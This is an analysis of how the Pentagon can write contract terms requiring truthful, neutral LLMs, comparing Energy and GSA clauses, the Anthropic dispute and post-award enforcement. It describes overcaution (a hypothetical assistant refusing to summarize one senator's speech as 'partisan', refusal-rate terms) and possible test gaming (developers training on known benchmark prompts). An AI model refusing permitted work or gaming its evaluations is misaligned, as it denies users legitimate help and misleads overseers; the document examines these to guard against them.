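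The word "systematically" protects contractors, since one slanted answer among thousands is not a pattern. But the word is missing from a later paragraph, under which the contractor "will ensure" that default responses don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. A strict reader could apply that requirement to a single answer. A drafter who borrows from the clause should use the same standard in both places.

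"Any viewpoint" is also too broad, because an accurate answer disfavors false viewpoints, and Energy included no rule for which prevails when accuracy and neutrality conflict. The order partly avoids this problem because Trump wrote of manipulating responses in favor of dogmas, and plainly stating the evidence is hardly manipulation.

Energy's clause also omits an exception in Trump's order, which allows developers to encode partisan judgments that are readily accessible to the user. Energy's letter repeats this exception in its definitions, but the clause excuses only answers that a user explicitly requested. A developer that published a slanted system prompt could comply with the order and still put the contractor in breach of the clause.

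Energy demands less on accuracy than on neutrality, which is a strange priority for a department that buys so much technical work. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, such as curated data, suitable benchmarks and safeguards against invented content. It must also document the model's known weaknesses and warn users about them. The clause doesn't require the model itself to acknowledge uncertainty, although the letter's definition of truth-seeking does. An assistant that confidently gave one casualty figure for a battle with conflicting records might therefore comply if its user guide warned that it was unreliable on military history.

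Contractors must also test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using matched prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. They must recheck compliance every year and give the government summaries on request. The paragraph on testing describes the test questions as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so a vendor can't tell who is supposed to write them or what writing them would cost.

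The terms on repair are clearer. If Energy finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must promptly propose and carry out a fix at no additional cost. For repeated or systemic inaccuracies, it must take reasonable corrective measures on a schedule that both sides agree. These can include changing the settings or updating the documentation, which a reseller can do without access to the model's weights. A careful vendor will include the expected expense of repairs in its price, so the government will still pay for them, but the vendor then has a reason to choose a model that is unlikely to need them.

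### How GSA's wording changed

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and an informal draft in March, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On June 17 it published a revision for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which left open whether GSA would use a class deviation or formal rulemaking. GSA chose a class deviation in late September. Contracting officers could use the new clause immediately and had to use it from October 19.

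Pentagon buyers may encounter this clause directly. GSA runs contracts that other agencies order from, and the March draft defined "Government" to include any entity that may buy through GSA. If the command's reseller sells through one of these contracts, GSA's terms will probably apply to the purchase, and the Pentagon's work-statement language would add to them.

| Choice | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
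|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Neutrality | No manipulation for dogmas such as DEI; no intentional encoding of partisan judgments | No mention of DEI; a list of forbidden methods | Explicit duty gone; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Other companies | Contractor answers for every AI service provider | Separate terms for four supply-chain roles | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
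| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days | Within seven days, with an allowance for emergencies | Within seven days |
| Government's tests | No duty to disclose them | Disclosure if the government relies on them for adverse action | Government keeps the right to run automated tests |

In June, GSA excluded LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors. But Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The clause does not cover AI that contractors use internally, unless they deliver the tool to the government, give the government access to it, or the contracting officer decides otherwise.

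*GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors thought the June draft was an improvement but wanted more changes. GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule and that the clause conflicted with normal commercial practice. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license that contractors would grant the government but asked for a phased introduction and less paperwork (PSC, 2026).

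A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was using the feedback to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify definitions and make the clause more commercially workable. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so vendors have to infer its reasoning from the text. It evidently accepted much of the criticism of the strict duty and of the terms for subcontractors, but it kept the clause and its own testing. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but told Will that several areas could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

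### A promise of results or a promise to try

The changes to the strength of the duty matter more to vendors than GSA's other revisions. The March wording, "commercial efforts", is legally imprecise, but it let a contractor argue that it had done what companies in its market normally do. Jenner & Block identified the unbiased AI terms as the one area where GSA became stricter in June. The firm warned that, with the qualifier removed, a contractor could no longer use an AI provider's commercial practices to excuse noncompliance.

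Suppose the headquarters assistant gives the wrong year for a treaty. If the contractor promised to ensure truthful answers, the error is a breach on a literal reading, however careful the contractor was. If the contractor promised reasonable efforts, a judge would look at whether it chose a suitable model, tested it and corrected errors that users reported. The contractor could keep that promise even if the assistant failed a large share of the command's tests, as long as no reasonable measure would have improved the assistant.

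Companies that sell other firms' models objected strongly to the June wording. Palantir wrote that holding a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's probabilistic system was "irrational and contrary to established procurement law", as Will reported in August. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that integrators and users of LLMs cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" and should answer only for what they control.

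These are good objections to a promise of perfection, but much weaker ones to a promise to reach a stated score. A reseller doesn't control how a developer trains its model, but it can test the model first and decide not to offer it if it fails. Companies already promise that online services running on rented servers will be available 99.9% of the time. With a measurable target, the two sides also don't have to argue about what efforts were reasonable.

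GSA's final wording has other problems. In March, GSA required an AI system to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The final clause requires reasonable efforts to make the LLM "respond to user prompts" of that kind and to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Because this duty omits the word "truthful", it literally requires the contractor to try to make the model respond. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty has its own "must", so it could be absolute rather than limited to reasonable efforts, but grammatically it applies to the contractor instead of the model. A court would probably read the sentence according to its evident purpose, but the Pentagon has no reason to copy it.

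### Intentions or answers

GSA's March draft prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a system's outputs. In June, GSA listed ways they might do so. The list, quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), includes training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts and references that the model retrieves while answering. Jenner & Block thought the list made the prohibition harder to evade.

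It also made ordinary development decisions look suspicious. Every developer selects training data, and leaving out extremist forums or including more newspapers can affect how a model discusses politics. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to clarify that the principles don't cover such ordinary, good-faith decisions. The law firm Baker Botts had raised a similar problem with the March draft, which gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures. State laws increasingly require companies to test AI for demographic bias, and the firm feared that the government could treat this testing as prohibited ideology. Energy's clause requires contractors to run such tests, so a company selling to both Energy and GSA could have faced conflicting demands.

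An intent rule is especially weak when the contractor is a reseller. GSA wrote that "the Contractor" must not intentionally encode judgments, but a reseller that only provides access to a model has encoded nothing. GSA addressed this problem in March by making the contractor responsible for its AI providers' compliance. A military drafter who copied only the sentence about intent would omit that responsibility.

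A standard for answers covers slant that nobody intended. That may seem unfair to the developer, but the command can measure slant without having to establish anyone's intent. This seems the better main rule for an office tool, because an officer who receives a one-sided briefing paper has the same problem whether the slant was deliberate or accidental. A ban on intentional bias is still worth including to cover deliberate bias that the tests miss.

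The final GSA clause states neither rule explicitly. Its requirement to supply documents on request still mentions the "unbiased AI principles", but GSA cut the list of those principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". She added that the executive order limits how far GSA can go.

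That limit applies to the Pentagon too. Vought requires contract terms on both principles, but a Pentagon officer who copied GSA's final wording would have a direct term on accuracy and only an indirect one on neutrality. GSA may believe that document requests and testing rights are enough, but a military buyer would be unwise to rely on that when it is easy to add one sentence on neutrality.

### Which companies the duty binds

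The command has no contract with the developer, so it needs a flow-down clause to bind the developer. This clause requires the reseller to put the same terms into its own agreements.

The Energy Department took the simplest approach and required contractors to pass its clause to subcontractors at every tier. Its instructions cover engineering, advisory, support and technology services that involve AI. Read literally, this requirement means that an engineering firm using an AI system on a project must pass the clause to the company that drills its soil samples. But the clause might not bind the AI system's developer, because a company that licenses software to a reseller on its usual commercial terms might not count as a subcontractor.

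GSA avoided that loophole in March with the term "Service Provider", which covered anyone who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not they were a subcontractor. The contractor was responsible for all of them. In June GSA defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and wrote separate terms for each.

Nvidia objected that the June terms would apply to publishers of open models who never receive government data and have no relationship with the government. Because those publishers couldn't meet the terms, the rule would exclude their models from federal contracts. The Professional Services Council also considered the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models. More than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had signed a July letter urging protection for such models.

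Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA largely agreed. Its final clause passes terms only to subcontractors that handle government data, while the main contractor stays responsible for carrying out the clause. Contractors don't have to extend the rules on foreign control to fully open models, whose publishers release the architecture, weights, code and data. The exception doesn't cover models whose publishers release only the weights.

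Andrews's principle works well for protecting data but badly for neutrality. A cloud company that hosts the assistant may process every prompt without affecting any answer, while a developer that hands over a finished model may never see a prompt, even though its training determines most of what the model writes. For truth-seeking and neutrality, the terms should bind whoever can change the answers. That would include a developer that keeps updating the model and an integrator that adds filters, but not the cloud company or the people who drill soil samples. The terms also wouldn't bind the publisher of a free model that the contractor downloads and never updates, and the contractor would be responsible for choosing that model.

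### Notice when the model changes

Developers often replace and adjust their models, so the assistant that scored 94% in the directorate's test could behave differently a month later, under the same name and at the same price.

Energy requires advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content-moderation settings if the changes are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. It sets no minimum notice period, so notice given the day before a change might comply.

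In June, GSA required contractors to give 30 days' notice before a planned material change, including replacing an LLM. If a change might increase bias or reduce truthfulness, the contractor had to give notice within seven days of identifying it, or as soon as practicable if the change was unplanned or resulted from a security emergency. The final clause keeps the seven-day rule for changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less truthful.

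Seven days is a short deadline, but in both drafts it ran only from when the contractor identified the change. A reseller that never tests for bias will never identify an increase, so it will never have to report one. Energy's trigger is better in this respect because the developer always knows when it has changed a safety policy. The reseller may not know, which is another reason to require a promise from the developer.

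Notice also doesn't help much if the old model disappears before anyone can test the new one. In March GSA asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide access to both versions, for at least 30 days for a major update and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the final clause combines notice of changes, access to the successor and testing by the buyer, and recommends the same structure for private contracts. While both versions were available, the directorate could give them the same prompts and see which answers had changed.

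### Whether vendors can see the tests

The March draft let GSA test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose and which counted as government data. The contractor had to provide the tools for automated testing of the live system. In June GSA agreed to disclose the benchmarks and methods, but only when it cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action. The Association for Competitive Technology wanted a description of the benchmarks and a reasonable period to correct problems before any termination.

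Each side has a sound argument. A developer that knows the prompts can train its model to pass them, and the buyer then learns nothing. But a vendor that doesn't know the subject or the passing score can't check whether it meets the standard it has agreed to, or set a sensible price for doing so. The final clause adds to the uncertainty by letting the government assess "other factors determined by the Government".

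The government can publish the rules of the test and keep the prompts secret. Vendors would know the topics, how the grader scores answers and what counts as a pass. If an assistant fails, the government would show the vendor the answers behind that decision, then write new prompts for the retest. Universities run exams in much the same way, and students rarely object.

### A sample term for the headquarters assistant

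The following language is an illustration for the directorate's hypothetical purchase. It is not the Pentagon's template or any agency's approved text.

> 1. "Assistant" means the model and version named in the Contractor's proposal, with its system prompts, filters and search tools.
> 2. When a user asks for factual information or analysis, the Assistant shall give answers that the evidence supports. It shall tell the user when reliable sources are missing or disagree.
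> 3. Unless a user asks for a particular viewpoint, the Assistant shall not favor a political party or position on a question that the evidence leaves open. It shall help users equally well when they make matching requests from opposed sides.
> 4. The Contractor shall not deliberately build partisan judgments into the Assistant. If the Contractor learns that the developer has done so, it shall inform the Government and the Assistant's users.
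> 5. The Government may at any time test the Assistant in the form its staff use. Attachment A states the topics, scoring rules and passing scores for paragraphs 2 and 3. The Government may keep its prompts secret but shall show the Contractor the failed answers on which it bases a demand for correction.
> 6. If the Assistant fails a test, the Contractor shall, within 30 days and at no extra cost, correct it or offer a replacement that passes.
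> 7. The Contractor shall give 30 days' written notice before anyone replaces the model or changes its system prompts or filters, and shall provide access to both versions during that time. If the Contractor learns of a change too late to give that notice, it shall notify the Government within seven days of learning of the change.
> 8. The Contractor shall obtain a written promise of the notice and access in paragraph 7 from every company that can change the Assistant's answers.
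> 9. This section prevails over any license or terms of use.

The definition covers the whole product because a reseller's filter can slant a neutral model's answers. It also specifies the version, so the reseller can't substitute a cheaper one and claim it still delivered "the assistant".

The accuracy term requires the assistant itself to report uncertainty, whereas Energy's clause leaves that to the documentation. The neutrality term applies only to questions that the evidence doesn't settle, so the assistant can contradict a false claim without breaching the term. If the reseller disputes whether a question is settled, the directorate can cite the accepted answers it recorded before the test.

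The term on deliberate bias is modest because the reseller can only control its own conduct and report what it learns. Like Energy's clause and GSA's later texts, it doesn't mention DEI. Naming one body of ideas in a contract would lead to arguments about whether others were acceptable.

Attachment A turns the duties into passing scores, and the directorate should allow for chance when it sets them. If it required 94% on 200 new pairs to match the assistant's earlier score, an assistant whose true rate was exactly 94% would fail by chance about 42% of the time. With a passing score of 90%, or 180 pairs, the same assistant would fail only about 1% of the time, and an assistant whose true rate had fallen to 85% would still pass only about 3% of the time. These figures again assume that the pairs are independent. The attachment should also require a correction if the failures favor one side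 by more than chance would readily explain, even when the total score is acceptable.

The reseller can't retrain its model, so the correction term lets it offer another one. Thirty days may be too short if the replacement needs a new security approval, and the contracting officer might agree to more time. A complete contract would also declare these duties material, as M-26-04 requires, and state the remedies for a failed correction.

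The notice term keeps GSA's 30 days, but the shorter notice period starts when the contractor learns of any listed change, whether or not it has measured an increase in bias. The reseller must obtain only notice and access from the developer. A large developer is unlikely to promise free repairs for a $4 million sale, which may matter little to it, and some developers will refuse even to give notice. The solicitation should ask for the developer's signed promise as part of the offer, so that the contracting officer learns of any refusal before award.

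The officer could make the term much shorter for the Air Force depot's parts-tracking software. The accuracy test would compare the model's summaries with real repair records. The neutrality duty would remain because M-26-04 requires it, but it would take only one sentence, and nobody would need to write 200 pairs of political prompts.

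## Fitting the requirement with the Pentagon's other demands on AI vendors

A contract with terms on truth-seeking and neutrality may also have to allow the military "any lawful use" of the AI and require the vendor to deliver new models within 30 days of their public release. Both demands come from the AI strategy that Secretary Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. Harper mentions neither in describing the October memo, so an officer who uses Tenaglia's templates may have to reconcile the three demands without help.

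### What "responsible AI" now means

The Department of War's strategy covers both neutrality and freedom of use in one paragraph on what "responsible AI" means at the Pentagon. In it, Hegseth barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses" and wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Three days later, in a speech quoted by the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2026), he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

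Trump's order treats truth-seeking and neutrality as separate requirements, but Hegseth objected to ideology only where it makes answers less truthful. A developer that secretly trained a model to add an opinion on gun control to otherwise accurate answers would violate the order, though perhaps not Hegseth's rule. But Hegseth made no exception for disclosed judgments, so a vendor that relies on disclosure to comply with the order might still violate his rule.

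The Pentagon used to mean something broader by responsible AI. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The equitable principle concerned unintended bias, such as a system that works worse for some groups because of gaps in its training data, whereas Hegseth's word "tuning" suggests deliberate action by a developer. A 2022 strategy built on the principles. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for military program managers, that the deputy secretary who signed the strategy rejected the idea that an ethics review before purchase, or a last check before fielding, would be enough.

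Both versions require military AI to be lawful. The earlier one also made Pentagon staff responsible for managing a system's risks throughout its life, while Hegseth's definition mostly lists qualities to demand of a vendor's model. Defense One described the change more bluntly in its headline, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth did not expressly repeal the 2020 principles, but he ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing guidance with his strategy. Congress still requires ethical principles in the assessment framework due in June 2027, so the Pentagon can't drop the subject entirely.

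### "Any lawful use" and the acceptable use policy

Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". This requirement is broader than M-26-04 because it covers AI other than LLMs and doesn't exempt national security systems. It would apply to both the classified targeting aid and the headquarters assistant.

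The Pentagon seems to have carried this out at least in part. It got the term "any lawful use" into its largest deals. In May it announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had all accepted the term on classified networks, according to Claw Times, a minor site relaying a report in The Guardian. Inside Government Contracts reported in February that the Pentagon had not released the contract language. No standard clause appears to have become public since, so a contracting officer buying a $4 million office assistant has no public text to copy, though contracting staff may have a clause internally.

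M-26-04 requires every LLM vendor to submit its acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, while the Pentagon also wants a term that permits any lawful use. The two demands are compatible in principle, because the buyer can read a policy without agreeing to it. But if the vendor's documents form part of its proposal, as Tenaglia recommends, and the contract incorporates the whole proposal, the developer's prohibitions could become contract terms alongside the clause that permits any lawful use.

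The officer can prevent this by stating that the vendor submits the policy for information only and that the policy does not limit the government's use of the product. The last paragraph of the sample term for the headquarters assistant wouldn't be enough, because it gives priority only to the terms on truth-seeking and neutrality.

A reseller can't give the command more rights than it has from the developer. If the developer's policy bans some lawful military use, the developer might cut off the service even if the command has followed its own contract. The solicitation should ask vendors to list every restriction that could block a lawful use and to state, with the developer's signature, whether the developer will waive it. Vendors needn't list warnings about accuracy, since these don't restrict what the military may do.

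The assistant's users will probably never use it for anything that a ban on weapons work or surveillance would prohibit. But Hegseth made no exception for low-risk tools, so an officer who wants to accept such a ban should get a superior's approval and record the reason.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic lost its place as a Pentagon supplier after refusing to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. It had kept contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude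 was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. The Pentagon also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The dispute was over limits on use, not the Unbiased AI Principles. Bot Mutiny summarizes the Pentagon's stated reasons as the refusal itself, Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards, and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. None of these involves false or slanted answers, so Claude could have passed every test of truth-seeking and neutrality and still been excluded.

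Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under the narrower statute. She called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also found it telling that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with the company, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), her ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for its refusal.

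On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 supply-chain law. The majority held that a developer can create a supply-chain risk by shaping how its product works, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the company's free-speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that the next vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

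Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for a label that also makes the company lose its business with other defense contractors.

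Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, on the day Tenaglia signed his memo, 17 former national security officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

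While the ruling stands, a vendor that insists on a use restriction risks losing much more than one sale. Some vendors may respond by submitting vaguer acceptable use policies, which would give buyers less evidence about the two principles.

### Refusal rates in OpenAI's deal

Even if a license allows the military to use a model for any lawful purpose, the model can still refuse requests. The Pentagon apparently wanted to address refusals by contract too. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, covering the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One OpenAI document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, as having "minimal refusal rates".

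OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon also says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then retracted the confirmation. In a separate document from February 6, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. The two sides had not released the final text when the article appeared. The records, supported by OpenAI's account, are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they don't establish what the final contract says. They also don't include a measured refusal rate.

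OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* points out that OpenAI also accepted the "any lawful use" standard. Both could be true if the restrictions cover only what the law already forbids, but outsiders can't check this without the full contract.

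An office that wants fewer refusals should define "refusal" carefully. A crude count might treat an honest answer such as "the records conflict" as a failure and push the vendor toward a model that always gives a number. A better contract term would count only cases in which the assistant declines a lawful task it could have done, and would exclude cases in which it declines to present a false claim as fact.

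### New models within 30 days

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a "primary procurement criterion", as he did model objectivity, but did not say which should take priority if the vendor with the fastest updates has the more slanted model.

It is unclear whether the office has put the 30-day rule into practice. In April, Courtney wrote that security approvals routinely took three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, so existing procedures could not satisfy the rule. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects. Those projects include GenAI.mil, where the rule may be easiest to meet because the Pentagon could approve the platform once instead of each model separately.

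Quickly replacing a model can make a buyer's documents and test results out of date. For example, a command that switched to Claude Mythos 5.1 based on the older model's results would have missed both the new model's better even-handedness and its weak results on honesty under pressure.

The sample term for the headquarters assistant requires 30 days' notice of a new model, with access to both versions. If the reseller gives notice on the day of public release, the command can switch on day 30 at the earliest, just in time for Hegseth's deadline. If the new model fails a test on day 20, the reseller must correct it and the directorate must retest it within the remaining ten days.

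Hegseth asked for arrangements that make deployment within 30 days possible, but he did not order every office to switch to every new release. The contract can require the reseller to offer each new model within that time and let the command decide when its staff start using it. A few volunteers could try the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. Where a security approval takes months, the directorate can finish its tests during the wait, so the two principles add no delay.

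The directorate can also prepare most of the work in advance. It needs only the new model's card and a list of changes. A computer can run 200 pairs of prompts quickly, though officers still have to read the failures. They should hold some unused prompts back, especially if their supplier is one of the four large developers. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon may share benchmark datasets with those companies under the 2025 agreements, so a developer could already have seen a test that the military uses widely.

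Courtney proposes matching the time for checks to the risk. Chatbots and document summarizers would get automated certification within 72 hours, and tools that support missions, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon has not adopted this plan, but an office could borrow the idea. The headquarters assistant would mostly fit the 72-hour group. Seventy-two hours seems long enough to run the automated tests but rather short for reading the answers.

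An officer who runs out of time might seek a waiver from the monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Hegseth created with power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. The board could probably waive the directorate's own tests, but not the contract terms that Trump ordered. The two principles come from an executive order rather than a statute, but Hegseth can't override the president, so he can't authorize the board to do so.

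### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for moving quickly because military AI is a race and the Pentagon can't compete with models that are "months or years old". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models don't do quite what people intend. FPRI (2026), a foreign policy institute, adds that the Pentagon's historical failures have been in adopting technology rather than inventing it. Delay also matters for office tools. If a newer model makes fewer errors, staff are left with a less truthful assistant for every month spent on paperwork.

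Procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman argues in *Governance as a "Blocker"* that Hegseth wrongly treats speed and oversight as a zero-sum choice. He listed security approvals, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate. Once a board can waive them, they become negotiable instead of baseline requirements. She also argues that "any lawful use" terms shift risk management from the vendor to the government, because the vendor no longer rules out dangerous uses and the military has to decide which lawful uses are unwise.

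Tillipman's most practical objection is that Hegseth made model objectivity a leading criterion without giving contracting officers a method for judging it. Tenaglia's templates partly address this by telling officers which documents to request, but Harper reports no guidance in them on judging the answers. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the acquisition workforce. In a March essay, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) called governing AI through the terms of individual purchases "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

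The missed July demonstrations don't settle the argument, because the Pentagon has not explained the delay. But Tillipman's point about staff is hard to answer. If models are replaced every few months, staff have to read new cards and check new test results just as often, and flexible templates leave much of that work to the judgment of offices that are losing people.

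## Enforcing the requirement after award

Suppose that three months into the contract, a staff officer asks the headquarters assistant to summarize speeches on the defense budget by two senators, a Republican and a Democrat. The assistant writes a full page on the Republican's speech but declines to summarize the Democrat's because it is "partisan". The officer suspects bias and reports it. Harper describes no remedies in the October templates, so for now the best guides to what should happen next are the White House documents, ordinary contract law, and the terms that the Energy Department and GSA have written.

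### From a complaint to a finding

The officer could use the vendor's feedback channel or the reporting process that Vought told agencies to set up, but it is better for the command to get the report first. A prompt may contain controlled information that doesn't belong in a vendor's general inbox, and the command can't enforce a term if it never hears about breaches. Under the Energy Department's clause, contractors must sort and address the reports they receive, but they only have to summarize them for the department if it asks.

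The report should include the whole conversation, the date, the model version and any attached documents. An LLM may answer the same prompt differently next time, so a complaint of bias without these details could leave the command with nothing to show the vendor.

The directorate then has to decide whether a bad answer is isolated or a sign of a fault. Vought wrote of "outputs" that violate the principles, which suggests one answer can be a violation, but he didn't say when a violation justifies action against the vendor. Energy's clause requires corrections only for "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies and "material instances of systematic bias".

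The directorate can first give the assistant each speech 20 times. If it refuses the Democrat's speech once, the officer probably saw a chance lapse, and the directorate can log it without investigating further. If it refuses 14 times, the fault is repeatable, but party may not be the cause. Staff could swap the senators' party labels and try other speeches to check whether the assistant is reacting to a word or to the length of the file.

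They should also run the test without the command's standing instructions. If the refusals stop, those instructions caused them and the reseller has not breached the contract. If the fault comes from a filter the reseller added, the reseller can fix it alone. If it comes from the model, the reseller will need the developer's help or a different model.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of slant, because people tend to notice answers that offend them and miss those that flatter their views. But several similar complaints are a good reason to test a model. If ten offices each receive one complaint about the same model, none of them will see a pattern unless someone collects the reports, which M-26-04 doesn't require. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has a forum for resolving responsible-AI issues that could collect them. GAO recommended in October that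 the officer define the forum's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, so it may not be ready to do so.

### Notice and correction

Once the directorate has evidence of a fault, the contracting officer takes over and sends the reseller a written notice, which should identify the term at issue, show the failed answers and set a deadline. GSA's June draft required a similar notice before a contractor could owe removal costs. According to Crowell & Moring, the government had to give specific written notice and enough information for the contractor to understand the finding and correct the problem. The March draft included neither requirement.

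Under Energy's clause, the contractor must submit and carry out an acceptable correction plan within a period the department sets. The plan can include more testing, redone work and new documentation, all at the contractor's expense. The sample term for the headquarters assistant allows 30 days.

In the example, the reseller finds that a filter it updated the previous month blocks speeches containing certain campaign slogans, and removes the filter within two days. The directorate tests the assistant on new speeches, the assistant passes, and the contracting officer closes the file. Most valid complaints should end at about this stage, because a reseller that can fix the fault has little reason to risk a $4 million contract.

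Sometimes the vendor will find a fault before the agency does. GSA's final clause gives contractors 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Pentagon buyers could easily add this duty to their contracts.

### When noncompliance is material

Vought wrote that agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". By calling a requirement material, an agency tells the vendor that the government would not knowingly have awarded the contract, or paid in full, unless the vendor met that requirement. The stated purpose is to support termination for default (ending a contract because the contractor failed to perform) "in cases where the vendor refuses to take corrective action" on an identified violation.

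Vought's memo, M-26-04, makes material the requirements "identified in (a) and (b)". In that part of the memo, the two preceding subsections are the minimum and enhanced lists of vendor documents. Read literally, the memo makes the system card and the feedback channel material, but not truthful or neutral answers. Vought may have intended the reference to cover more. The Department of Energy avoided this ambiguity by declaring both the principles and the transparency duties material, and a Pentagon drafter should do the same. Otherwise a vendor with complete paperwork and a slanted model could argue that it had met every material requirement.

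The limit to cases of refusal matters more. A vendor that ignores the notice or replies that it will change nothing has plainly refused, but a reseller that asks the developer for a fix, gets no answer and offers another model has not. The hardest case is a vendor that keeps trying to fix the assistant and fails. M-26-04 offers little support for terminating that vendor's contract. But Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, refers only to termination for noncompliance "following a reasonable period to cure", so an honest failure to fix the assistant in that time would be enough.

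Vought's wording also doesn't remove the government's rights under its standard contract terms, which generally allow it to end a contract when the contractor fails to comply. The sample term requires a correction or a passing replacement within 30 days, so a reseller that provided neither would be in default however hard it tried. Without this firm duty, an officer would have a much weaker case against a cooperative vendor.

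### Remedies short of termination

The available remedies depend heavily on which agency's terms are in the contract.

| Remedy | Where it appears | When the government can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding payment for affected work | Energy's clause | After the contractor fails to correct the problem in time |
| Suspending particular AI functions | Energy's clause | After the contractor fails to correct the problem in time |
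| Recording the failure in performance ratings | Energy's clause | After the contractor fails to correct the problem in time |
| Suspending all use of the LLM | GSA's final clause | At any time |
| Charging the vendor for removal | Trump's order and GSA's final clause | After termination for the vendor's noncompliance |

Withholding payment works best when the contractor delivers separate items. It is harder to apply to a subscription, because the AI assistant may have written thousands of acceptable summaries in the same month that it refused to write a few speeches. If the contractor can't correct a defect, standard commercial terms also allow a price reduction, which may be easier to justify than paying nothing.

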